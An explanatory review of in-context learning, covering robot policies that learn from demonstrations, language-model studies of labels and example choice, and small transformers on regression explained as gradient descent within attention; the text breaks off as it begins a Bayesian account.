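# In-context learning in models that act: what VIMA, its successors and the surveys show

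## What in-context learning means for a model that acts

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples, demonstrations or experience in its input, while its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) stay fixed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their paper on the language model GPT-3. They put a few worked examples before a new question, and the model continued the pattern. Researchers have since looked for the same ability in models that act, such as those that play games or control robot arms.

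Suppose a robot arm is at a table with a red block, a blue block, a left box and a right box. The arm can already pick up either block and drop it into either box, but nothing on the table shows where each block should go. A person records one demonstration by steering the arm to put the red block in the right box, then rearranges the table. When the recording is added to the model's input, the arm moves the red block from its new position to the right box, without any retraining of the model.

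In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) built an even simpler version, in which a point on a plane must travel to one of several landmarks and the correct landmark differs from task to task. Without a demonstration, the model can't know which landmark is correct. In their survey *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this as the general case, saying that context matters when the current scene and the robot's existing skills don't determine the right action.

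### Changing the input or changing the weights

A policy is a model that maps what an agent has observed, and its context, to the next action. At time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ (camera images, joint angles) and produces an action $a_t$ (a motor command). Its history in the current attempt is $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. With $C$ for the task information in the input and $\theta$ for the weights, the policy is

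$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid C, h_t),$$

the probability of each possible action given $C$ and $h_t$. In the broad sense "context" (or "prompt") covers everything the model receives at the time of use, recent history included. The notation sets $h_t$ apart because it grows with every step the agent takes.

There are two ways to teach such a policy a new task. Fine-tuning trains it further on examples of the task, which changes $\theta$ to a new $\theta'$, and the policy $\pi_{\theta'}$ can then do the task with no demonstration in its input. In-context learning keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes only $C$, so two different demonstrations produce two different behaviours at the same table, and each behaviour is lost when its demonstration is removed.

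In-context learning is appealing in practice because it saves data and training. *RoboCat*'s developers (2023) fine-tuned their robot-arm agent on between 100 and 1,000 human-steered demonstrations of each new task. Fine-tuning differs from in-context learning because it changes the model's parameters, however many demonstrations it uses. Some systems run training updates on a single demonstration, and Huang and colleagues still count this as a change of parameters. Dong, Li and colleagues make the same distinction for language models in *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). They describe few-shot learning in the general sense as adapting a model's parameters to a handful of examples, which in-context learning does not do.

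### How a policy reads a demonstration

Models for this work usually use a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) described an equivalent for robots in *A Generalist Agent*, which introduced Gato, a DeepMind model with 1.2 billion weights. They cut each camera image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each patch takes one place in the sequence. They mapped each joint reading or motor torque to the range from −1 to 1 and rounded it to one of 1,024 levels, each with its own token.

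A demonstration is then a series of tokens in which each recorded observation is followed by a separator and an action. To run Gato, the operator puts the demonstration first and appends the current observation. The model generates an action one token at a time, software decodes the tokens into a command, the arm moves, and the next observation is added to the end of the sequence.

Attention is the operation inside a transformer that brings information from one place in the sequence to another. The network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It combines them as

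$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ is one token's query, key or value. Each entry of $QK^{\top}$ scores how well one query matches one key ($K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped). Each query and key has $d$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing as $d$ increases. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by $V$ gives a weighted average of the values for each query.

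Suppose the gripper is hovering over the red block, and the query at that moment scores 2 against the demonstration step in which the gripper closed on the red block and 0 against two other steps. The shares are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the information the model passes forward comes from the relevant step. A moment later the query and the shares have changed, but $\theta$ has not. Duan and colleagues, who used an earlier form of attention, plotted these shares for a six-stage stacking job and found roughly six peaks along the demonstration.

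Pretraining, the broad training that comes before any particular use, decides whether a network does anything this sensible. Language models pretrain by predicting the next token of text. Policies mostly pretrain by behaviour cloning, which means predicting the actions an expert took in recorded examples. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the typical objective as the log-likelihood of the desired action, so in the present notation training lowers

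$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t^{*} \mid C, h_t),$$

where $a_t^{*}$ is the expert's action. The quantity is small when the policy gave that action a high probability.

What the model learns depends heavily on what $C$ contains during this training. Duan and colleagues took two demonstrations of the same task from different starting layouts, gave the network one as context and trained it to predict the actions in the other. Copying the movements in the first demonstration would fail because the blocks are in different positions, but identifying the task from it helps the network predict the actions.

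A demonstration in the input is of little use to a policy that never had to rely on one in training. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, using expert play from one task in MiniHack, a family of dungeon games. They trained one transformer on single recordings and another on sequences of several recordings, then gave both one expert demonstration of a labyrinth task absent from training. The transformer trained on sequences of several recordings scored 0.780 on average, and the other scored −0.323.

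### Instructions, demonstrations and the agent's own trials

An instruction ("put the red block in the right box") or a goal image, such as a photograph of the table after the task is done, specifies the result, and the policy must work out how to achieve it. VIMA, a robot model whose prompts mix words and pictures, builds on this kind of context.

A demonstration also shows the order and manner in which a task is done. It may be a recording of the robot with all its actions, or a video of a human hand, which contains no robot actions. Duan and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps by giving one policy the whole demonstration and another only the final state. They could do this in their stacking tasks because the final arrangement of blocks fully identifies the task. Both policies were almost perfect on short tasks, but as the number of stages grew, the policy with the whole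 demonstration did better, possibly because the other had to work out for itself which block to stack first. A longer context can also make a policy worse. In the landmark problem, where the end point contains all the relevant information, the policy that received only the final state generalised best.

An agent can learn without a teacher from a record of its own trials, which contains earlier observations and actions and usually a reward or some other sign of success. If a robot arm drops the red block in the left box and gets no reward, it can use that failure to guide its next attempt. Agents that improve from their own trials without weight updates are doing in-context reinforcement learning. Moeini and colleagues identify its characteristic sign as in-context improvement, meaning that performance rises as task-related experience accumulates in the context. A record of trials can also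 reveal physical facts that a demonstration leaves out, such as a surface's friction or how tightly a part fits.

### Task recognition and task learning

A model that succeeds after reading examples may have learned the task, or may only have recognized one it already knew. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this question open in a footnote. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested it experimentally in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They use "task recognition" to mean using the context to identify a task the model already learned in training, and "task learning" to mean acquiring from the context a rule that training did not supply.

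Pan and colleagues tested models on text classification, where each example pairs an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. A model that only recognises tasks ignores the pairing. It can tell from the kinds of input and the list of labels that, say, the task is to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In one condition, the researchers chose the labels at random, so models could still recognise the task but could learn nothing useful from the pairing. In another, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers or letters, so that only the pairing carried information.

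With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased, though even a model with 350 million weights beat chance by about ten points with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose with both. Given 16 examples, two of the largest models did as well as they did with the ordinary correct labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues later found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

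The same distinction applies to the arm. Suppose its training included many episodes of sending red blocks to the left box and many of sending them to the right. The policy then only has to choose between two known routines based on one demonstration, which is task recognition. Suppose instead that the demonstrations show small blocks going into the third slot of a tray, medium ones into the first and large ones into the second, and that training contained no rule linking size to slot. The policy now has to learn the rule from the context to place the next block correctly, which is task learning. The grasps and movements are the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues propose two similar tests and an intermediate one in which the robot must combine a familiar colour rule with a familiar order rule.

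Task recognition and task learning are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle arbitrary labels by mapping them back to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

An arm that puts the red block in the right box may have learned a rule or recognised a routine, or it may put red blocks there whatever anyone shows it, and we can't tell which from its success alone. Raparthy and colleagues faced this problem with their game agents. For eight held-out tasks (tasks kept out of training and used only for testing), they recorded the score and how often the agent's action matched the demonstrated action in the same state. Both were high in the labyrinth, but in two large mazes the score was fairly high even though the agent's actions seldom matched the demonstration. A smaller maze of the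 same type had been in the training data, so the skill probably came from the weights.

A low score can also be misleading. In a river-crossing task, the agent mostly chose the demonstrated actions but still scored badly, because a small mistake there cannot be undone. Measuring how closely the agent's actions match the demonstration is useful for showing that the demonstration drove its behaviour. It does not distinguish learning a new task from recognising one seen in training. That requires knowing what the training data contained, which developers do not always disclose.

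### What acting adds to answering

When a model acts, each action changes the world and therefore the model's next input, whereas a language model that labels a film review is finished once it has answered. Raparthy and colleagues say this is why acting leaves less room for error. Chance events or the agent's own moves can lead to states that appear in no demonstration, and the agent cannot recover from some of them.

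The block-stacking episodes in Gato's robot tests last 400 steps, or 20 seconds. If every step carried an independent 1% chance of an error that made the attempt fail, only $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%, of attempts would succeed. Real errors are not independent and a good policy corrects many of them, but the calculation shows how a policy can be right at nearly every step and still fail at the task.

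Copying the demonstration is not enough when a game is unpredictable. One of the baselines in the MiniHack experiments was a lookup table that found the current state in the demonstration and repeated the expert's action. In a fully predictable game, the table plays as well as the expert. The experimenters made the games unpredictable by having the previous action repeat at random, which pushes the agent off the demonstrated path. In those games, the transformer beat the table. Training on unpredictable games also gave better results on new tasks, even predictable ones. This is probably because, in a predictable game, the recording in the context is identical to the one the network must predict, so the network only needs to learn to copy.

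The agent's own history causes a subtler problem because the policy also uses past actions as evidence about the task. If two tasks look alike and the policy samples an action for the wrong one, that action enters $h_t$ and makes the wrong task look more likely at the next step. Reed and colleagues call this "self-delusion" and put a successful demonstration in Gato's prompt partly to prevent it.

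The policy also has to keep the goal of the demonstration while working out new movements to achieve it. The joint commands that reached the red block yesterday will miss it if the block is now ten centimetres to the left. A change of embodiment (the body that performs the task) makes this harder, because a human hand and a two-fingered gripper share no joint commands.

It is also unclear which details of a demonstration are part of the task. Huang and colleagues give the example of a pause. The recording can look the same whether the demonstrator is waiting for glue to set or merely hesitating, but the robot needs to reproduce the pause only in the first case.

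### From block stacking to Gato

Three of these works show the early development of in-context learning. In 2017 Duan and colleagues trained a policy on 140 block-stacking tasks and tested it on 43 others, giving it one demonstration each time. They designed both the network and its training for this purpose. GPT-3, in 2020, was not designed this way. Brown and colleagues trained its 175 billion weights to predict text, then typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. On a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Gato, in 2022, combined the two approaches. It was a single transformer trained on 604 tasks, from Atari games to stacking blocks with a real arm, and a demonstration in the prompt indicated the task. This worked for tasks it had trained on, but in new environments, early tests found no significant gain from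 a demonstration over no prompt. Reed and colleagues attributed this to the context, which held only 1,024 tokens when a single image could take more than a hundred, so they fine-tuned the model instead. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 0.5% for a model trained from scratch on the same task. Context length may not have been the only obstacle, though. *REGENT* (2024), a paper on agents that adapt in context, points out that Gato had trouble with an unseen Atari game even after fine-tuning, where prompt length matters much less.

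## Language models given examples: what the general surveys report

Labelling sentences is one of the simplest uses of in-context learning. Dong and colleagues define the general case as follows. A language model $\mathcal{M}$ receives a query $x$ and chooses among candidate answers $Y = \{y_1, \dots, y_m\}$. In front of the query stands a demonstration set

$$C = \{I,\ s(x_1, y_1),\ \dots,\ s(x_k, y_k)\},$$

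where $I$ is an optional instruction and $s(x_i, y_i)$ is an example input with its answer, in a fixed template. A scoring function $f_{\mathcal{M}}(y_j, C, x)$ rates each candidate, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j \in Y} f_{\mathcal{M}}(y_j, C, x).$$

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The first example pairs "a dull, lifeless plot" with "negative", and the second pairs "sharp and very funny" with "positive". The query, "I would happily watch it again", comes last with its label left blank. The model assigns a probability to every token that could fill the blank. If "positive" gets 0.60 and "negative" gets 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the model predicts "positive".

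Reading off the label's probability like this is called direct scoring. Perplexity scoring instead fills the blank with each candidate and measures how predictable the whole text is. Channel scoring measures how probable the review is given each label. In Dong and colleagues' timings, with eight examples in the prompt, perplexity and channel scoring took on average 2.6 and 2.9 times as long as direct scoring.

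The survey's taxonomy has three branches. The first covers training, both pretraining and an optional extra round before the model is used. The second covers the prompt: which examples to include, how to rewrite and order them, how to phrase the instruction and how to score the answers. The third covers analysis of what affects performance and why the method works.

### Choosing and ordering the examples

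Dong and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples, with eight examples in each prompt and accuracy averaged over five tasks. Top-k takes the examples whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are closest to the query's. Vote-k uses a graph of similarities and the model's confidence to choose a diverse and representative set. MDL, short for minimum description length, starts from near neighbours and keeps the subset and order that would let the model encode the label most compactly.

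| Model | Top-k | Vote-k | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.5 | 34.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-J | 63.9 | 50.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 69.4 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.5 | 70.5 | 70.9 |

The best method depends on the model, and the size of the effect depends on it even more. MDL did best on GPT-2 and top-k on the other three models, but the choice of method changed the score by 19.5 points on GPT-2 and by one point on Llama 3. On the two older models, at least half of vote-k's shortfall against top-k came from one task, sorting news stories into four topics, where both models scored about 25% with vote-k, which is chance. Llama 3 did better on that task with vote-k than with top-k or MDL. The gaps between top-k and MDL on the three later models are too small to rank the two methods. The news test had 1,000 items, and that sample size alone makes each score uncertain by more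 than a point.

When a prompt contains very few examples, the choice of examples matters a good deal. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five open models of three to nine billion weights on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). When the prompt held a single example, most models did best if its label was "entailment" (the second sentence does follow). A few representative examples did as well as larger sets, or better. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that whether one example beats none depends heavily on which example it is. Examples they selected for doing well across many different orders did worse than examples picked at random. Random selection was also unreliable in *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of tracing software requirements, where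 some random sets did better than a prompt without examples and others did worse.

Eight examples can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and Dong and colleagues list finding a good order among the field's unsolved problems. Rules of thumb include putting the example most similar to the query last, or going from simple to complex. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, for every model and task. Reordering a set changed accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.97 points, compared with 2.25 points for changing the set while keeping the order fixed. The 15 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5 nano. Accuracy generally varied less in larger models. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to the choice of examples (2.0).

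Li and colleagues also offer a partial solution to the search problem. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on a separate set of labelled questions was enough to get over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they sampled. But the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than an average order on another.

### What the labels contribute

Pan and colleagues modelled their random-label test on one in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). Random labels still show which answers are possible, but not which answer goes with which text. Min and colleagues tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with direct and channel scoring, on up to 26 datasets with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

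Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source reduced them by 3 to 16 points in three of the four settings that Min and colleagues compared. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, but by at most 2 under channel scoring. Prompts with only the texts, or only the labels, did about as badly as prompts with no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, these models do not learn new tasks when they read examples.

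Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that averages hid a lot of variation between datasets. They corrupted a growing share of the labels on 17 classification datasets. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels corrupted, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. On one hate-speech dataset it fell by 0.815 points per percentage point, and on a few others it rose slightly. Accuracy changed least on datasets where the models struggled even with correct labels and so had little accuracy to lose. The scoring method also explains part of the disagreement, because channel scoring makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels.

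Random labels only remove information, whereas flipped labels contradict what a model learned in training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class on six binary classification tasks and flipped every example's label. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows its examples should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance.

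In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, much less than small ones did. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, Google's PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above chance with 540 billion.

The distinction between task recognition and task learning reconciles most of these results. Pan and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models of up to 13 billion weights with 16 examples. At that scale, correct and random labels give similar scores, but the scores differ more in larger models. With 32 examples, the largest models did better with arbitrary labels than with familiar labels assigned at random, so learning an unfamiliar pairing helped them more than recognising a familiar task.

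The point at which this happens depends on the task. In Pan and colleagues' tests, accuracy with arbitrary labels rose steeply with model size for sentiment but much less for natural language inference. Even a supposedly arbitrary label can have a meaning for models, which associate the digit 0 with negative sentiment, so the researchers drew a new assignment of symbols to labels for every prompt.

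### Training a model to use its examples

A model trained to predict ordinary text sees few passages that look like a list of worked examples. Dong and colleagues call an extra round of training that makes up for this "warmup". Warmup changes the weights once, and they then stay fixed for all later tasks. In multi-task warmup, each training prompt contains several demonstrations from one of many tasks, and the model learns to predict the last answer.

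This kind of training improves scores, but it does not necessarily teach the model to use the pairing of inputs with labels. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained this way, and it lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points when the labels were random, less than the other models in the study. Their explanation is that the prompt's format and the list of labels are easier to exploit than the pairing, so training rewards the model for relying on them.

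Symbol tuning removes that shortcut. During the extra training, it replaces labels such as "positive sentiment" with arbitrary symbols, so the model can find the answer only from how the examples pair inputs with labels. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, has a more mixed effect. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. At 8 billion weights, instruction tuning added 9.6 points on arbitrary labels. With flipped labels, Flan-PaLM did not fall below chance at any size, whereas PaLM went as low as 31%. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning new pairings but also more reliant on the usual meanings of words.

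Another option is to fine-tune on the task while keeping examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested this on tasks where "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings. Prompting alone did very badly, and the combination did much better. But fine-tuning changes the weights for each task, so in-context learning can explain only part of the result.

### Retests on newer models

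Small open models still have trouble with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy over eight tasks with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct examples and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On short film-review sentences, flipping the labels lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 47.4%. That is close to chance, as with GPT-3, so the examples had disrupted the old meaning of the labels without establishing the new one.

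Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size cannot adopt flipped labels goes further than the evidence. The study's main measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so every model scores zero. The study's eight examples are also only a quarter of the number Wei and colleagues used on two-way tasks. And *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights adopted flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. Some of these were state-space models, which carry a running summary of the input instead of attending to all of it.

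A stronger test of task learning uses a rule that contradicts the training data. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. Under one rule the model must add a hidden constant to every result, so that 123 + 10 might equal 138, and under another it must reverse the digits before and after calculating. Ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer about 20% of the time. GPT-5 scored 19.8% with no examples, 73.3% with eight, 83.3% with 64 and 87.2% with 512. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights stayed between 17% and 19% throughout.

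GPT-5's gain is hard to explain as recognition of ordinary arithmetic, because ordinary arithmetic usually gives the wrong answer here. The gain could still come from a subtler kind of recognition, since any large model's training data includes adding a constant and reversing digits. GPT-5 also reasons in writing before it answers, so it can try out a rule and check it.

Stating a rule generally works better than giving examples of it. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with the rule and no examples, but 47.2% with 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 was the exception, scoring slightly higher with 512 examples than with the rule alone (83.7%), and highest with both (96.4%).

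O'Brien and colleagues also found that larger models did not always score higher. At 512 examples, the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 51.1% and the 32-billion-weight one 57.6%. Specialised training could lower scores. With 64 examples, a 7-billion-weight version trained for mathematics scored 20.4%, against 34.7% for the general version. Some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. Across four phrasings of the instruction, with eight examples, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.4 points for GPT-5 and 13.5 points for Llama 3 8B.

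De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, is more sceptical. The study covered four models and nine families of formal tasks, with up to 100 examples and 1.89 million predictions per model, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper. The choice of model and prompt style mattered less as the number of examples grew. But accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks, whereas a model that had worked out the underlying rule should do about equally well on them. De Wynter takes this as a sign that models pick up regularities in the prompt but generalise from them only to a limited extent.

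*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models could form an internal representation of a structure present only in the prompt, yet performed poorly on a further task that depended on it. Adding solved examples of that task did not fix the problem.

The older finding that models are sensitive to the choice and order of examples has held up well. How much harm random labels do depends on the dataset, the scoring method and the size of the model, so the claim that they do little harm is not a general rule. Larger models tend to follow the pairing of inputs and labels more closely, but training and task difficulty can outweigh size. None of these retests repeats the random-label experiment on a leading model, so it is unknown how far such models rely on recognition in everyday tasks.

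### From a few examples to hundreds

A context window of a million tokens can hold thousands of short examples, but adding more does not keep raising accuracy. Min and colleagues saw little gain beyond eight examples. In the altered-arithmetic test, GPT-5 levelled off at around 32, and Llama 3 8B got sharply worse after 128. TechTalks (2025) reports that the models De Wynter tested often peaked between 50 and 100.

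In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), every model improved at first as examples were added to the prompt, then peaked and got worse, with a sharp drop past 900 examples. Three examples in the prompt did as well as tuning the weights on 5,000, so prompting was far more efficient when data was scarce. With more data, tuning overtook prompting because it kept improving and prompting did not.

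One response is to use the extra room in the prompt to repeat the difficult examples. The method in *Refract ICL* (2025) identifies these by first having the model answer the examples unaided.

Context length may be part of the problem. On *CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning new knowledge from supplied material, most models solved 25–35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longer contexts, at 16.2%. Longer contexts also contain more to learn, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone. This matters for robots even with a single example, because a 400-step demonstration with over a hundred tokens per image takes up more than 40,000 tokens.

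Long contexts can still be useful. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 42 long agent tasks, one with a context of 200,000 tokens and the other with a million. Both could also keep notes in files. The version with the longer context scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Its context was filled with a record of its own work on the task, which may be more useful than another labelled sentence in a prompt that already has hundreds.

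### Open problems

Dong and colleagues list computation as an open problem, because each added example makes every query longer. Researchers have tried compressing the examples into a few vectors, but this tends to reduce accuracy or require access to the model's weights, which companies with closed models do not provide. Million-token context windows have relaxed the limit on length, but longer queries still require more computation.

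Good examples are also scarce, especially in languages with little annotated text. A model can write its own, and Min and colleagues' results suggest the easier method of pairing unlabelled texts with random labels. Both methods depend on the model having already learned the task, so they help little with an unfamiliar rule, where correct examples matter most.

The hardest problem is establishing whether a model has learned something new. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, find the contrast between task recognition and task learning too narrow, because it rests on relabelling classification examples. They prefer to discuss skills, which they define as functions that could have generated the data. In skill recognition the model selects a function it met in pretraining, while in skill learning it acquires one it had not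 met there. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, describe in-context learning as more than memorisation of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

Mao and colleagues' definition suggests testing whether a model can fit examples generated by a function absent from its pretraining. But nobody can be sure what was absent when a model was trained on much of the internet. Researchers who want to be sure train their own transformers from scratch on functions they choose, and most use networks of fewer than six layers to keep the computation manageable.

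## Small transformers trained on regression: how fixed weights can learn from the input

Most of these experiments use linear functions, because researchers can calculate the best possible prediction and compare the network with it. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on nothing else. For each training sequence, a program draws a list $w$ of 20 random numbers, which defines the function $f(x) = w^\top x$ (multiply each of the 20 entries of the input $x$ by the matching entry of $w$ and add the products). It then draws random inputs and computes their outputs. The transformer receives

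$$x_1,\ y_1,\ x_2,\ y_2,\ \dots,\ x_k,\ y_k,\ x_{k+1}$$

and has to predict $y_{k+1}$. Training lowers the squared error of this prediction for every value of $k$. Because each sequence has a new $w$, the network does well only if it works out the function from the pairs in front of it.

The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights and was trained on 32 million functions. Least squares, the standard of comparison, chooses the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With 20 examples and no noise, only one $w$ fits, so least squares makes no error. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It also stayed close to least squares with fewer than 20 examples, when many functions fit the data.

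Memorizing the training functions can't explain this result. If the network had picked the closest match among the 32 million functions it saw in training, its error would have been about 0.2. A network that Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 different functions did nearly as well, although picking the closest match among those would have given an error of about 0.5.

The procedure the network learned has limits that least squares does not. Tripling the size of the inputs raised the error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58. Drawing all the examples from one region of the input space and the query from another gave a smaller error, 0.004.

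Transformers can also learn more complex families of functions. Garg and colleagues trained one on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. After 100 examples of a new tree, the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-learning program. These trees depend only on whether each input is positive or negative, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received just the signs.

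Whether this is task learning depends on what counts as a task. Each function is new, but it belongs to a family whose members the network learned to identify during training. Mao and colleagues classify such results as skill learning, and note that the function family must appear both in training and in the prompt. Duan and colleagues' block-stacking policy was similarly tested on new arrangements of a kind it had seen in training.

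### Gradient descent inside attention

Gradient descent, the usual method for training a network, computes how the error changes with each weight, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that one attention layer can carry out such a step on the examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

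Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line $y = 2x$, and a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$. Half the summed squared error is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w - 2)^2 + (2w - 4)^2\right],$$

and its slope is $(w - 2) \times 1 + (2w - 4) \times 2$. At $w = 0$ the slope is −10. A step of size 0.1 therefore moves $w$ from 0 to 1.0, and the model predicts 3.0 at $x = 3$. The right answer is 6, so one step has covered half the distance.

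Linear attention is attention without the softmax. Let the query be the new input, 3, let the keys be the example inputs, 1 and 2, and let the values be the example outputs, 2 and 4. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds the results and scales the sum by 0.1:

$$0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3.0.$$

The two answers agree because they are the same sum in a different order. With step size $\eta$ and new input $x_q$,

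$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x_q \;=\; \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q).$$

Gradient descent first computes the bracket on the left, which is the new weight, 1.0. Attention never computes this weight because it starts by comparing the new input with each example. Training fixes the step size of 0.1 in the layer's weights, and everything else comes from the context.

More layers can perform more steps of gradient descent. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the first layer also subtracts the new weight's prediction from each example output, leaving remainders of 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. A second layer applies the same sum to these remainders and gets 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. A second step of ordinary gradient descent gives the same answer.

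Training finds this solution, at least in the simplest case. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on functions of ten variables, with ten examples each. Its predictions matched those of one step of gradient descent with the best step size, and both got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the error unchanged, which would be unlikely if the two layers worked differently. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues later proved that the best such layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adjusts the step for each direction.

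The resemblance to gradient descent weakens as the networks become more realistic. Trained networks with two or five layers did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce them only by adding a transformation of the inputs. Networks with ordinary softmax attention also resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared transformers of different depths with several textbook methods. One was ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. For a single weight it gives

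$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the two pairs above this is $10/(5 + \lambda)$, so $\lambda = 0$ gives the least-squares answer of 2 and $\lambda = 1$ gives about 1.67. Transformers with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, a large transformer's predictions followed ridge regression with the best possible $\lambda$ for each noise level.

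Akyürek and colleagues also examined a trained network with probes, small extra networks that predict a given quantity from its activations. On functions of four variables, a probe could recover the sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, the order in which a learning algorithm would compute them. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

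The gradient-descent account has a further problem, because each token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, reports that this restriction turns the construction into a version of gradient descent that may never converge to the best solution. The networks of Garg and Akyürek had the same restriction and came very close to the best solution, so they were probably computing something else. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that softmax attention may perform kernel gradient descent, which replaces the product $x_i x_q$ with another measure of similarity.

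### Averaging over possible tasks

A different account starts from what an ideal predictor would do. If an unknown task $T$ produced the examples in the context $C$, the best prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over all the tasks it might be:

$$p(y \mid x, C) = \sum_T p(y \mid x, T)\; p(T \mid C).$$

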